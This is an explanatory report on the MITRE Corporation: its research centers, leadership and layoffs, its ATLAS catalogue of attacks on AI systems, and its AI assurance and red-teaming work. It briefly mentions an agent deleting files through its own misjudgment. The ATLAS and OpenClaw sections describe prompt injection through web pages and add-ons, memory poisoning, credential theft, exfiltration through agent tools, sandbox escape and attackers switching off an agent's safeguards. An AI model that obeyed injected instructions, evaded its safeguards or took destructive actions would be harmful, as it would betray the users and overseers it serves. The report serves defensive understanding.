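# MITRE's leaders and its work on AI assurance and security

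## What is MITRE, and who leads it and its AI work?

The MITRE Corporation is an American not-for-profit company that does research and engineering for the US government. It was founded in 1958, has headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, and McLean, Virginia, and employs roughly 7,000 people. Its name is not an acronym. MITRE mainly runs six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for agencies including the Air Force and the Internal Revenue Service. Computer security staff elsewhere know it mostly for its public catalogues of how attackers behave. ATT&CK covers conventional computer networks, and the newer ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

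MITRE also tests AI systems for government agencies and gives advice on AI policy. It uses "AI assurance" to mean finding, assessing and managing risk throughout the life of an AI-enabled system so that the system works effectively for its stakeholders. The system includes the AI model, the users and the setting. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or hostile user.

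### Research centers that may not compete

An FFRDC is a body that an outside organization runs for the government to meet a long-term need. Its sponsor, a government agency, pays for the center and sets its tasks. In return for that steady relationship, the center accepts limits on its business. According to MITRE's *R&D Centers*, the law bars FFRDCs from manufacturing products or competing directly with industry.

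Federal purchasing rules forbid an FFRDC to bid against private firms for government work, unless the work is running an FFRDC. This is because an FFRDC's staff see information that normal contractors don't, including the sponsor's plans and its other suppliers' confidential data. If an FFRDC could read its rivals' designs and then bid against them, it would have an advantage they couldn't match, and its advice on which bid to choose would be hard to trust.

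MITRE runs these six:

| Center | Sponsor | MITRE executive responsible |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) | Keoki Jackson |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | Kerry Buckley |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service; co-sponsors are Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce | Kevin Toner |
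| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | Yosry Barsoum |
| Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services | Stephen Ondra |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Yosry Barsoum |

Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), a ranking of government contractors, puts MITRE 24th with revenue of $1.79 billion, including $1.32 billion (about 74%) from defense.

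The contract for the National Security Engineering Center illustrates how MITRE is funded. The Air Force handles it on behalf of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, the center's primary sponsor. MITRE receives the contract without competition and earns no fee beyond its costs. For the year from October 2025, the contract was worth up to $699.5 million. HigherGov's *FA870225CB001*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, estimates that this pays for 3,834 full-time workers. Congress helps determine how much work the center does, since it appropriates that work in staff-years. When the Air Force expected more staff-years, it raised the contract's ceiling by $221.9 million, according to the award notice in Defense Daily.

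That one-year contract ended on September 30, 2026, but MITRE almost certainly still has the work. The year was an option under a longer basic contract, and GovCon Wire's *MITRE Secures $101M Air Force Contract Modification for NSEC Support* gives that contract an end date of September 30, 2028 and a ceiling of $5.28 billion. MITRE therefore did not have to win the center again in 2026; the Air Force only had to exercise the next yearly option. Whether it has done so is unconfirmed, but a lapse would be surprising because its contracting office had just cut the time needed to award the option from four months to one week, as Collins reports in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*.

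The civilian contracts are long too. The renewed aviation contract runs through 2030 (MITRE, 2022), and the cybersecurity contract runs through 2029 (MITRE, 2024). The Health FFRDC began a five-year term in October 2023 (MITRE, 2023). Defense Daily's *DHS Awards MITRE $862 Million To Continue Providing Technical Expertise* reports that the homeland security contract lasts up to five years and is worth up to $862 million. Long contracts give a sponsor an adviser that will still be there, and still know the system, when the next generation of equipment arrives. The drawback is that the sponsor rarely tests whether another organization could do the job better.

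### From air defense to the split of 1996

In 1958, engineers left MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to form MITRE as a not-for-profit corporation that would do the systems engineering for SAGE, the network of air-defense radars and computers they had been building. Systems engineering means making parts built by others work together, and the Air Force had trouble finding a for-profit company to do it.

MITRE soon took on other work, much of it civilian, including helping with air traffic control. By 1989, it had a non-military division of about 800 people. As the Cold War wound down, private companies complained that MITRE had an unfair advantage when it competed for civilian contracts. Their complaint was understandable, since MITRE had privileged access to government through its FFRDCs while also bidding for ordinary work.

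On January 29, 1996, the company split in two. MITRE kept the FFRDCs, which then served the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration. A new company, Mitretek Systems, took the non-FFRDC research for other agencies. It has been called Noblis since 2007.

The split kept MITRE out of civilian government only briefly. In 1998 it was running a center for the Internal Revenue Service, and it later added centers for homeland security (2009), Medicare and Medicaid (2012) and NIST (2014), the last with a contract worth up to $5 billion. All of this was FFRDC work, so the rules allowed it. The rules govern who may do a task, but they leave much room for argument about which tasks need an FFRDC, since consulting firms can also do some of the same work, such as helping a civil agency manage a program.

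### What Providakes built

Jason Providakes became chief executive in 2017 and retired in 2024, after 37 years at MITRE. By the company's own account he concentrated at the start on ["business transformation"](#) 

In mid-2020 he reorganized research and engineering into a unit named MITRE Labs, which took in about half of all employees. Until a later reorganization, most of MITRE's AI specialists worked there and were available to any sponsor that needed them.

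In 2020, MITRE set up the Center for Data-Driven Policy to give policymakers nonpartisan evidence and advice. MITRE's AI policy papers are part of this work. In 2019, the company had launched a foundation, MITRE Engenuity, to work with private firms on cyber defense. By 2020, the foundation's threat research center had 23 members, including Microsoft and Fujitsu.

An FFRDC works on its sponsor's problems. These newer bodies let MITRE work on problems that no single sponsor was responsible for, such as AI security, and speak to Congress and industry as well as to its clients.

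### Peters, the job cuts and the return to engineering

Mark Peters took over on September 3, 2024, after MITRE announced his appointment that June (MITRE, 2024). He trained as a geologist and made his career in nuclear energy. MITRE's *Mark Peters, Ph.D* lists senior posts at Argonne National Laboratory, at Idaho National Laboratory, which he directed, and at Battelle, a not-for-profit that manages national laboratories. Those laboratories are also FFRDCs, sponsored by the Department of Energy. Peters came to MITRE with more than 25 years' experience with FFRDCs, but not with AI in particular.

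In a Washington Times article in February 2025, Peters (2025) defended the FFRDC model, calling the centers "the glue" for many advances that government, companies and non-profits had made together. By then the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was already at work on MITRE's contracts.

On April 2, 2025, MITRE notified the state of Virginia that it would cut 442 jobs. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025) lists the civilian agencies behind 11 cancelled contracts, including the National Institutes of Health, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. DOGE put the savings at $28.5 million, but that figure may be unreliable because the New York Times had found DOGE's data full of accounting errors.

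Even at face value, the $28.5 million in cancelled contracts does not explain the loss of 442 jobs. If HigherGov's staffing estimate for the Air Force contract is about right, the government pays about $180,000 for a year of one person's work, so the cancelled contracts would have paid for about 160 people for a year. Peters gave a broader explanation, telling Nextgov (*Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold*, 2025) that some of the cuts fell on work that MITRE expected to lose later, and some on consulting that it had drifted into over the years. He said that looking like "consultants or a kind of job shop" was not MITRE's role. He wanted a return to FFRDC work and "hard engineering", and said that this shift was under way before DOGE sped it up.

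The admission is striking because it comes close to what private companies had complained of thirty years earlier. It was also convenient to say to a new administration that was cutting consulting contracts across the government.

The 442 jobs were only part of the reduction in MITRE's staff. MITRE had about 10,000 employees at the time, according to JoJack, so the announced cut was a little over 4%. By September 2025, Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025) put the number at about 8,000. In the summer of 2026, Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Mark Peters* gave "nearly 7,000", and NACD's *Mark Peters*, a profile from an association of company directors, gave more than 7,000. These are round numbers, mostly from short biographies, and some sources still give 10,000. But they suggest that MITRE lost a quarter or more of its staff in little more than a year, and the public record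 explains only a fraction of that loss.

In 2026 Peters reorganized what remained. On August 6, MITRE (2026) announced a Center for Engineering and Analysis under Glenn Daly, who had been with the company for 25 years. It brings together the teams for systems engineering, modeling, networks, electronics and emerging technologies. A second new title, vice president for the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital, appears in MITRE's *Our Board of Trustees*, which also lists the executives as of early September 2026. Nobody on that list has a title that mentions MITRE Labs. The new centers have probably replaced the Labs structure that Providakes created, although MITRE has not said so explicitly in either source.

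Peters answers to a board of trustees chaired by Rodney Slater, a former US transportation secretary. The board has plenty of national security experience. Its vice chair, Sue Gordon, was the second-ranking US intelligence official, and trustee Chris Inglis was the first national cyber director. Jonathan Moneymaker, who built the defense technology company BlueHalo, became the newest trustee in September 2026. He also chairs the boards of LeoLabs, a missile defense and space tracking company, and the US arm of Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker (Jamison 2026, *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees*). Such ties are common among people with this sort of experience, but they are a little awkward for an organization that sells its independence from suppliers.

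### Who runs the AI work

MITRE's AI specialists belong to the technical side of the company and work for sponsors across all six FFRDCs, none of which is an AI center. Authority over AI is therefore split between the sponsors, who decide which of their problems MITRE works on, and MITRE's technical leaders, who decide whom to hire, what tools to build and what to fund from the company's own research budget.

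The most senior of those leaders is Charles Clancy, who was chief technology officer and senior vice president for technology and engineering in September 2026. According to MITRE's *Charles Clancy, Ph.D*, he oversees the technical workforce, technology strategy, independent research, laboratories and partnerships with companies and universities. He started at the National Security Agency, working mainly on wireless communications, and then ran a national security research center at Virginia Tech. He joined MITRE in 2019 to lead its intelligence programs.

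Douglas Robbins was vice president for the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital in the same month, making him the executive most directly in charge of AI. He is an electrical engineer who rose through MITRE's Air Force work, particularly on command and control. An older MITRE biography, *Douglas Robbins*, lists him as vice president for engineering and prototyping at MITRE Labs, in charge of its innovation centers. He may be quite new to his current job, since Washington Technology's 2026 ranking lists Wen Masters as head of the AI and cyber center. A handover during the year would explain the difference.

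For some years, MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center was the home of its AI research and prototyping. Mikel Rodriguez led the center before he left for Google DeepMind, where he co-founded a team working on the secure deployment of the most advanced AI systems and helped develop the Gemini models. By 2024, Ozgur Eris headed the center. It is unclear whether he still does, or how the center fits into Robbins's new organization.

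Rodriguez returned to MITRE in July 2025 as a MITRE Fellow. Fellows are senior experts who direct risky technical projects and advise on important programs, so he can influence MITRE's AI work without managing it day to day. In MITRE's announcement (2025), Clancy said the appointment would speed up "AI adoption throughout the federal government", and the company listed its Federal AI Sandbox, a supercomputer for agencies' AI projects, among the resources available to Rodriguez. MITRE also mentioned security, but gave adoption more prominence. It is therefore helping agencies adopt AI quickly while also advising them on the risks. An engineering adviser can reasonably do both if it is willing to tell an eager sponsor to wait.

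Christina Liaghati led ATLAS as of 2024. The job involves coordinating MITRE staff and the companies and researchers who contribute to the catalogue, and it gives her more contact with the AI industry than most of her colleagues have. Neither she nor Eris is on the September 2026 executive list, but it includes only vice presidents and above, so their absence doesn't indicate that either has left.

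## How does ATLAS describe attacks on AI systems?

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. Each entry has a name, a number, a description and links to related entries. Before ATLAS, accounts of such attacks were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, an entry in CyberDefenders' online security glossary. Now a bank that catches someone copying its fraud-detection model can use the attack's shared name to look up what others know about it.

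### From a threat matrix to monthly releases

MITRE, Microsoft and a group of companies and academics created the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. It was a grid with the attacker's aims as column headings and ways of achieving each aim underneath. In June 2021, MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS, with its own website, 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, *June 2021*, 2021). A release note four months later listed 15 case studies and still 30 techniques (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021).

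Many early cases involved models that sort things into categories, such as malware detectors, spam filters and face recognition. In late 2023, MITRE and Microsoft added attacks on large language models and other generative AI. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, reported that the new case studies included a privacy leak through a ChatGPT plugin. In autumn 2025, the focus moved to AI agents (models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf), and the catalogue began to grow much faster.

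The table below shows that growth. The 2025 counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. The 2026 counts come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's official data file.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
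| Autumn 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37, going by their numbering | at least 67 |

Between autumn 2025 and July 2026, ATLAS gained 35 techniques, more than the whole catalogue had in 2021. MITRE switched to monthly releases, so the totals have probably risen again since July. The catalogue has grown partly because AI agents have given attackers more to aim at, and partly because MITRE has put more people to work on it and divided broad techniques into finer ones, so attacks have not necessarily multiplied at the same rate.

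### Tactics and techniques

A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. The same technique can serve several tactics. For example, ATLAS lists evading an AI model under three tactics, because an attacker might fool a model to get into a system, to stay hidden there or to do damage.

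Fourteen of the sixteen tactics come from the older ATT&CK. They roughly follow the course of a break-in:

- **Preparing and getting in:** Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access and Execution.
- **Staying in and gaining control:** Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion and Credential Access.
- **Exploring and gathering:** Discovery, Lateral Movement and Collection.
- **Finishing the job:** Command and Control, Exfiltration (stealing data) and Impact.

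MITRE rewrote the definitions to suit AI. Defense Evasion in ATLAS means avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. Lateral Movement means spreading from one part of a system to another, and it includes taking over AI agents because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

The two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching the model, from full knowledge of its internals to ordinary use of a product that contains it. It can also mean access to the physical place where the model collects its data, such as the street in front of a camera. This needs its own tactic because an attacker often doesn't have to break in to reach a model. Many models are open to anyone who signs up, and an attacker can learn a lot by asking them questions.

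AI Attack Staging is preparation aimed at a particular model. An attacker might train a stand-in model to practice on, tamper with the target's training data, or craft inputs to mislead it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to counter. Defenders can't observe the offline work before the attack arrives.

### How ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap

MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as complementary to ATT&CK, and the case studies support this. In one exercise, Microsoft's red team disrupted an internal cloud service by combining ordinary steps, such as finding a valid account, with inputs designed to fool a machine-learning model. In another case, a researcher needed no knowledge of AI to get into the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because the company had set up its registration page badly. The repository held passwords and keys to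 stored video.

The boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS has become less clear, and the two catalogues don't quite match. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The ATLAS file from July still has the single tactic. ATT&CK's October release added techniques that target or use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), while ATLAS includes attacks that use AI against other targets. One example is LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands. Ukrainian authorities reported it in 2025 and attributed it to a Russian state-backed group. A security team therefore has to consult both catalogues.

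### Mitigations, case studies and maturity grades

A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. MITRE released a draft set in 2023. ATLAS now links each mitigation to the techniques it counters and labels it with the stages of a system's life at which it applies. Some are ordinary security practices, such as encrypting sensitive data. Others are specific to AI, such as checking training data for tampering or requiring a person to approve an agent's actions.

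MITRE acknowledges that some of these measures have weaknesses. It says human approval slows work down, and recommends matching the amount of approval to the consequences of the task. It also warns that limiting the number of queries a user can make may not stop an attack that needs only a few.

Case studies describe particular attacks step by step in terms of ATLAS techniques. MITRE labels each one an "incident" or an "exercise". An incident is usually the work of a real attacker. In one, two people in China fooled a facial recognition service used by Shanghai's tax office and fraudulently collected $77 million. An exercise is a test or demonstration, usually by security researchers. MITRE's AI red team supplied one in 2020, when it fooled a commercial face identification service.

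In autumn 2025, MITRE added a maturity grade to each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or similar test on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it.

The grades measure the evidence for a technique, not how difficult it is. MITRE grades searching academic journals for information about a target as only Feasible, although any attacker can read a journal. This is presumably because there is a lack of case studies of attackers doing this. A low grade is therefore a weak reason for defenders to ignore a technique.

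### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, MITRE used ATLAS to analyze a fast-moving problem. OpenClaw, earlier called ClawdBot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through their usual messaging apps. It can run commands and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. On February 9, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four incidents from the previous two weeks or so:

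- **January 25:** The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some with no authentication. O'Reilly could obtain credentials for connected services and make the agent run commands.
- **January 26:** O'Reilly showed that an attacker could spread a poisoned add-on, called a skill, through a public registry. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It only warned them of the danger, but it could have compromised their computers.
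- **February 1:** The security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- **February 3:** The security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a web page could put the agent under an attacker's lasting control.

Security researchers reported or demonstrated all four. MITRE's report calls them incidents, but the ATLAS data file labels each one an exercise. The poisoned skill shows that the two can be hard to distinguish, since ordinary users ran it without knowing they were part of a demonstration.

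MITRE said it had found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but said in the next sentence that all the techniques had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". These statements are hard to reconcile. Most likely, the techniques were new to the catalogue, while the weaknesses behind them are common to many AI agents.

The report's main table matches OpenClaw's weaknesses to techniques, both old and new, and to mitigations. These are some of the most important:

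| Weakness | ATLAS technique | Mitigations that MITRE proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions hidden in web pages, messages and add-ons | LLM Prompt Injection | Screen what goes into and out of the model; restrict the agent's tools when it handles untrusted data |
| The agent stores all its memories together, whatever their source | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Protect the memory; log activity; separate the agent's components; limit its permissions |
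| One agent has access to files, credentials and the network | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Limit the permissions of agents and their tools |
| The agent can send data out without approval | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Require human approval; screen outputs; restrict tools |
| Opening a link can run malicious code | User Execution: Malicious Link | Still under investigation |
| Commands can run outside the agent's sealed-off environment | Escape to Host | Still under investigation |
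| An attacker can turn off the agent's own security features | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Still under investigation |

Together, the three gaps make up most of the one-click attack that DepthFirst demonstrated. MITRE had no specific remedy for changes to an agent's configuration, even though its investigation found them among the most common techniques, alongside prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools.

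MITRE was still right to publish, because OpenClaw's users needed a warning more than a complete table. By July 2026, MITRE had linked configuration changes to a new mitigation, AI Red Team, which calls for regular red teaming. Such tests can show whether an outsider can switch off an agent's safeguards, but someone still has to build controls that prevent it.

### Where the entries come from

MITRE relies heavily on outsiders to keep ATLAS up to date. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which began as part of the MITRE Engenuity foundation, started a project called Secure AI in 2024 so that member organizations could help. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, name 16 contributors:

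- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered.
- **Security companies:** AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet.
- **Technology, telecommunications and consulting companies:** Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Siemens, Sopra Steria and Verizon Business.
- **Health care:** HCA Healthcare.

The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also produced new ways for the public to submit entries and a filter that sorts techniques by maturity. This phase ended with the April 2026 release, and work continues in a new one.

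ATLAS's members give MITRE better information about companies that use AI or sell security for it than about the companies that build the most advanced models. Microsoft is a member, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed, so MITRE relies mainly on what they publish. In one case study, for example, MITRE drew on Anthropic's public report that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models.

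Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. One of the most active contributors is Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. It worked with MITRE on the agent techniques added in autumn 2025, of which there were 14 according to Vectra AI. Its contributions to the first 2026 update included a case study of malware that received commands through an OpenAI service.

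Companies like Zenity have a commercial reason to publicize attacks that their products are meant to stop. This doesn't make the attacks less real, and most case studies link to public reports that readers can check. But this incentive probably biases the catalogue toward the kinds of attack that security companies currently sell protection against.

Victims have less reason to report attacks, since a company gains little from announcing that someone fooled its AI. MITRE therefore runs an AI incident-sharing service alongside the public catalogue, and has promised protected or anonymous reporting. A case study from Norton's research group protects the victim by identifying the target only as a commercial detector of phishing websites. MITRE has also proposed a national center for sharing information about AI threats.

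### What ATLAS leaves out

ATLAS doesn't show how often attacks happen. Of the first 66 case studies in the July 2026 file, MITRE labels 48 as exercises and 18 as incidents. Several of the incidents did little or no harm. Someone inserted destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding assistant in 2025, but an error in the code stopped them from running. A piece of prototype malware contained a message meant to trick AI-based detectors, but the message failed against every model the security company Check Point tried.

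Other incidents were expensive, including one in which a man used fake licenses and wigs to get past an identity-checking system and collect at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The ratio of exercises to real incidents mostly reflects who publishes, because criminals and many victims don't want the attention that researchers seek for their findings.

MITRE has always been open about using demonstrations, and the maturity grades help readers tell them apart from real attacks. However, in the OpenClaw report, MITRE went further and used maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". The accompanying announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), makes a similar claim in its title.

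The OpenClaw analysis is more useful for deciding which weaknesses in OpenClaw to fix first than for predicting which techniques criminals will use. The evidence doesn't support such predictions. A technique that criminals have used once gets the same grade as one they use every day. And if a technique recurs in four demonstrations by researchers, that shows what researchers found effective, which may differ from what criminals will choose.

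Coverage also depends on when someone reports an attack and when MITRE writes it up. The OpenClaw cases entered the catalogue within two weeks of the events, while the Amazon Q case took about six months. EchoLeak, a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose company data without the user clicking anything, dates from May 2025 and entered ATLAS in June 2026. Monthly releases and rapid investigations should shorten these delays, but a defender who relies on ATLAS alone will sometimes learn of an attack a year late.

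The catalogue is also about attackers, so it largely excludes harm that an AI system causes by itself. ATLAS includes chatbots' tendency to invent names of software packages, but only because an attacker could publish malicious software under an invented name. If an agent deleted a company's files through its own misjudgment, the case would have no obvious place in ATLAS because there would be no attacker. Some mitigations, such as limiting an agent's permissions, would still help. But an organization that checked its system only against ATLAS could miss errors, bias and unwanted behavior that nobody had provoked.

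No independent study appears to have compared ATLAS with a separate record of attacks or tested whether organizations using it are safer. Most outside commentary comes from security companies, some of which have contributed to ATLAS. Microsoft, which helped create ATLAS, called it the "de facto Rosetta Stone" of AI security in MITRE's 2023 fact sheet.

Such a study might find a problem MITRE has already seen with ATT&CK. Organizations often measure their defenses by counting how many ATT&CK techniques they can detect. The center where Sundar directs research examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to techniques doesn't show how deep or how good the coverage is. An organization could make the same mistake with ATLAS by counting a technique as covered after defending against only one version of it.

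## How does MITRE test and assure AI for government agencies?

ATLAS covers deliberate attacks, but an AI system can also fail without being attacked. A hospital robot can get lost, and a passport checker can work worse for some groups than others. MITRE designed its assurance process to find such failures, as well as security vulnerabilities, before an agency relies on the system.

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) sets out MITRE's process in four steps. Much of the process comes from older standards for machinery, medical devices and computer security, but it also treats poor performance as a risk. For example, a robot that wastes an hour of a nurse's day without hurting anyone might pass a conventional safety review, but the lost hour would count against it under MITRE's process.

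### Four steps and a plan

The first step is to discover assurance needs. Assessors find out what problem the agency has, how the AI would help, whom it would affect and how people might misuse it. They look at what went wrong with similar systems and ask users and developers what worries them. They then write testable requirements.

Next, they characterize and prioritize the risks. They estimate roughly, without much measurement, how likely each one is and how bad the harm would be. The ranking depends heavily on the agency's mission.

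The assessors then evaluate the risks by testing. Early in development, this can be as simple as showing users a paper mock-up. A system close to deployment needs tests of each component, the whole system, the system with its users, and all of these in the place where they will use it.

Finally, they manage the risks. They might change the software, restrict access to data, train staff or tell the agency not to use the system for certain tasks. They then test again, because a fix can introduce new faults, and repeat the steps until they reach the level of assurance they want.

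The AI Assurance Plan grows along the way:

| Part of the plan | Contents | When the team writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the work | Activities, deadlines and resources; who does and approves each activity; the organization's AI policies | While discovering needs |
| Describing the system | The problem, intended uses and limits; testable requirements; the risk assessment | Mostly while discovering needs; the risk assessment follows during ranking and testing |
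| Keeping the system assured | Rules for records, software versions, changes, reported problems, monitoring and testing | While managing risks |

The plan guides the system's owners after deployment. For example, it specifies which changes to the system or its surroundings should lead the team to go through the process again.

The process has no pass mark, and an agency can read the plan and decide that the remaining risk is too high. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standards for matching the level of assurance to the stakes, so two agencies could follow the process faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

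### Why MITRE assures a use and not a model

Robbins and colleagues argue that assuring AI in general is not very useful and may not be feasible. The harm from an error depends on what people do with the output. A model that misreads one form in a hundred may be good enough for sorting mail but unacceptable for deciding who gets disability benefits. Developers may already know a general-purpose model's common faults, but an agency can't tell from those faults alone how they would affect its own work.

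This seems right, and MITRE favors regulating AI sector by sector for the same reason. But some defects, such as tampered training data, are present wherever a model is used, so fifty agencies that assess the same model separately will repeat a lot of work. MITRE's partial answer is a shared knowledge base of past assessments, test methods and data.

### A hospital robot, from start to finish

MITRE tried the process on five systems: a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot. MITRE has described the robot in the most detail.

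MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and wrote software for it to find a patient's room, check the patient's identity, measure vital signs with a camera, record them and return to its starting point. The team began the assurance plan at the outset and described the system in it during development.

Two hazards stood out. The robot could mistake one patient for another and put the readings in the wrong medical record, which might lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment. It could also get lost, which the team thought quite likely, and patients would then wait longer for care. Testing supported the team's assessment of both hazards, so the team changed the design.

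To prevent mistaken identity, the team added several checks of the kind hospitals already use, such as wristbands, names and dates of birth. The robot would now make a mistake only if several unlikely failures happened together. If each of three checks fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a confused patient who says yes to any name and any birthday makes two checks fail at once.

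For navigation, the team added a separate positioning system, essentially an indoor GPS, to check where the robot thought it was.

The team then repeated the process on the finished robot and listed 58 risks, some of which came from the new parts. It tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then tested the robot itself, including with human participants. The team concluded that the design controlled the risks adequately, although some components could be improved.

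Robbins and colleagues give no failure rates or number of trials, so readers can't check that conclusion. MITRE was also judging software that it had written. The pilot tested only the part of the process that comes before deployment, because the team wrote rules for monitoring the robot and handling later changes but never put them into practice.

### What the other pilots found

The most persuasive result came from the microscope, to which a company had added AI that marks possible cancer cells in the pathologist's view. MITRE's team wrote software that degraded the images in ways that occur in real laboratories: poor focus, different lighting, colored distortion and dark edges. The AI then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE (2024) advised the company to refine the product before anyone used it in a clinic. It did not report how much accuracy fell or what the company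 did next.

A review of identity-checking systems found that they captured documents and faces inconsistently, and that face matching worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Staff could also trust the systems too much or hardly use them. The systems were vulnerable to falsified documents, so MITRE suggested checking documents against an online database where security matters most.

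MITRE also learned from the pilots that assessors could stop after the first step and still deliver a useful report. The assessors found problems that no standard measurement would have caught. In one system, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the field, which made the outputs less valid.

None of this shows how much better the process is than what an agency would have done anyway. MITRE could test that by having two teams assess the same system, only one of which uses the process, and comparing the faults each team finds with those that turn up later in use. MITRE called the pilots "lightweight, rapid investigations", and nobody seems to have run this larger experiment.

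### The lab and its red-teaming guide

MITRE opened the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab on March 25, 2024 to test and assure AI for government agencies. An agency can ask the lab to identify risks, test a system or plan how to manage the problems that tests find. The lab has two rooms where researchers watch people work with AI, and software that records how users respond. Staff can build and test large language model applications in a separate computing environment. Another tool helps purchasing officials read suppliers' answers to government requests for information. MITRE wants other organizations to copy the lab, and counts a healthcare AI assurance lab at UMass, dated April 2024, as the first to follow its blueprint.

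Under the lab's red-teaming guide, the red team first meets the designers to learn how the system works, then plans an attack using evidence about real attackers, including ATLAS. After the attack, the team reports the damage and works with the defenders on better protection. Software called Arsenal can automate some ATLAS techniques through Caldera, MITRE's platform for imitating attackers. Working with the designers probably uncovers more weaknesses than attacking without inside knowledge would in the same time, but it is a poorer test of how far an outsider would get.

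MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the incoming administration, recommends that testers target the whole system, including its users and supply chain. It also warns that fixing the faults a red team finds doesn't make a system "safe", only "safer" in the areas the team examined.

MITRE has since made the method more practical. In May 2026, it reported that it had helped create playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot (MITRE, 2026). Their scripts let testers swap in different models, so an agency could repeat an attack after an upgrade. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera.

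### A language test for aviation

MITRE's clearest published work for a civil agency is a benchmark made with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE) tests how well language models handle aviation text. MITRE (2025) announced the benchmark in September and made it available to airlines and researchers, who can run it on their own machines and add their own data.

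The tasks include answering multiple-choice questions from an aviation exam, identifying hazards, labeling parts of air traffic control messages and finding an aircraft's tail number in a report. Some are easy to score because there is one right answer. Summaries are harder, so ALUE uses a second language model to break them into separate claims and judge each one.

This produces two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the important claims that the model included. ALUE combines them in an F1 score:

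F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a summary of an incident makes five claims, four of them correct, but the full list of important claims has eight. Precision is 80% and recall is 50%, so F1 is about 62%. The score is lower for a summary that is accurate but leaves out most of the important claims, and for one that includes everything but gets much of it wrong. The score also depends on the judging model, which can make mistakes. The instructions in MITRE's *ALUE* code repository recommend using a separate model as judge to reduce bias.

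Mangortey and colleagues, who developed the ALUE benchmark, found that general models struggled with aviation tasks, often rambling or ignoring the required format, unless they received structured prompts and worked examples. This is useful to a developer, but MITRE's announcement gives no scores and names no FAA system that passed or failed because of ALUE.

*Pre-Flight* (2026), which introduces a rival aviation benchmark, describes ALUE as flexible infrastructure for testing models on the airspace system and air traffic management. The newer benchmark complements ALUE by covering the operational knowledge that commercial users need. By MITRE's own reasoning, a good ALUE score can supply some of the evidence when assessors evaluate the risks of a particular air traffic tool, but it can't assure the tool on its own.

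### Two centers for NIST

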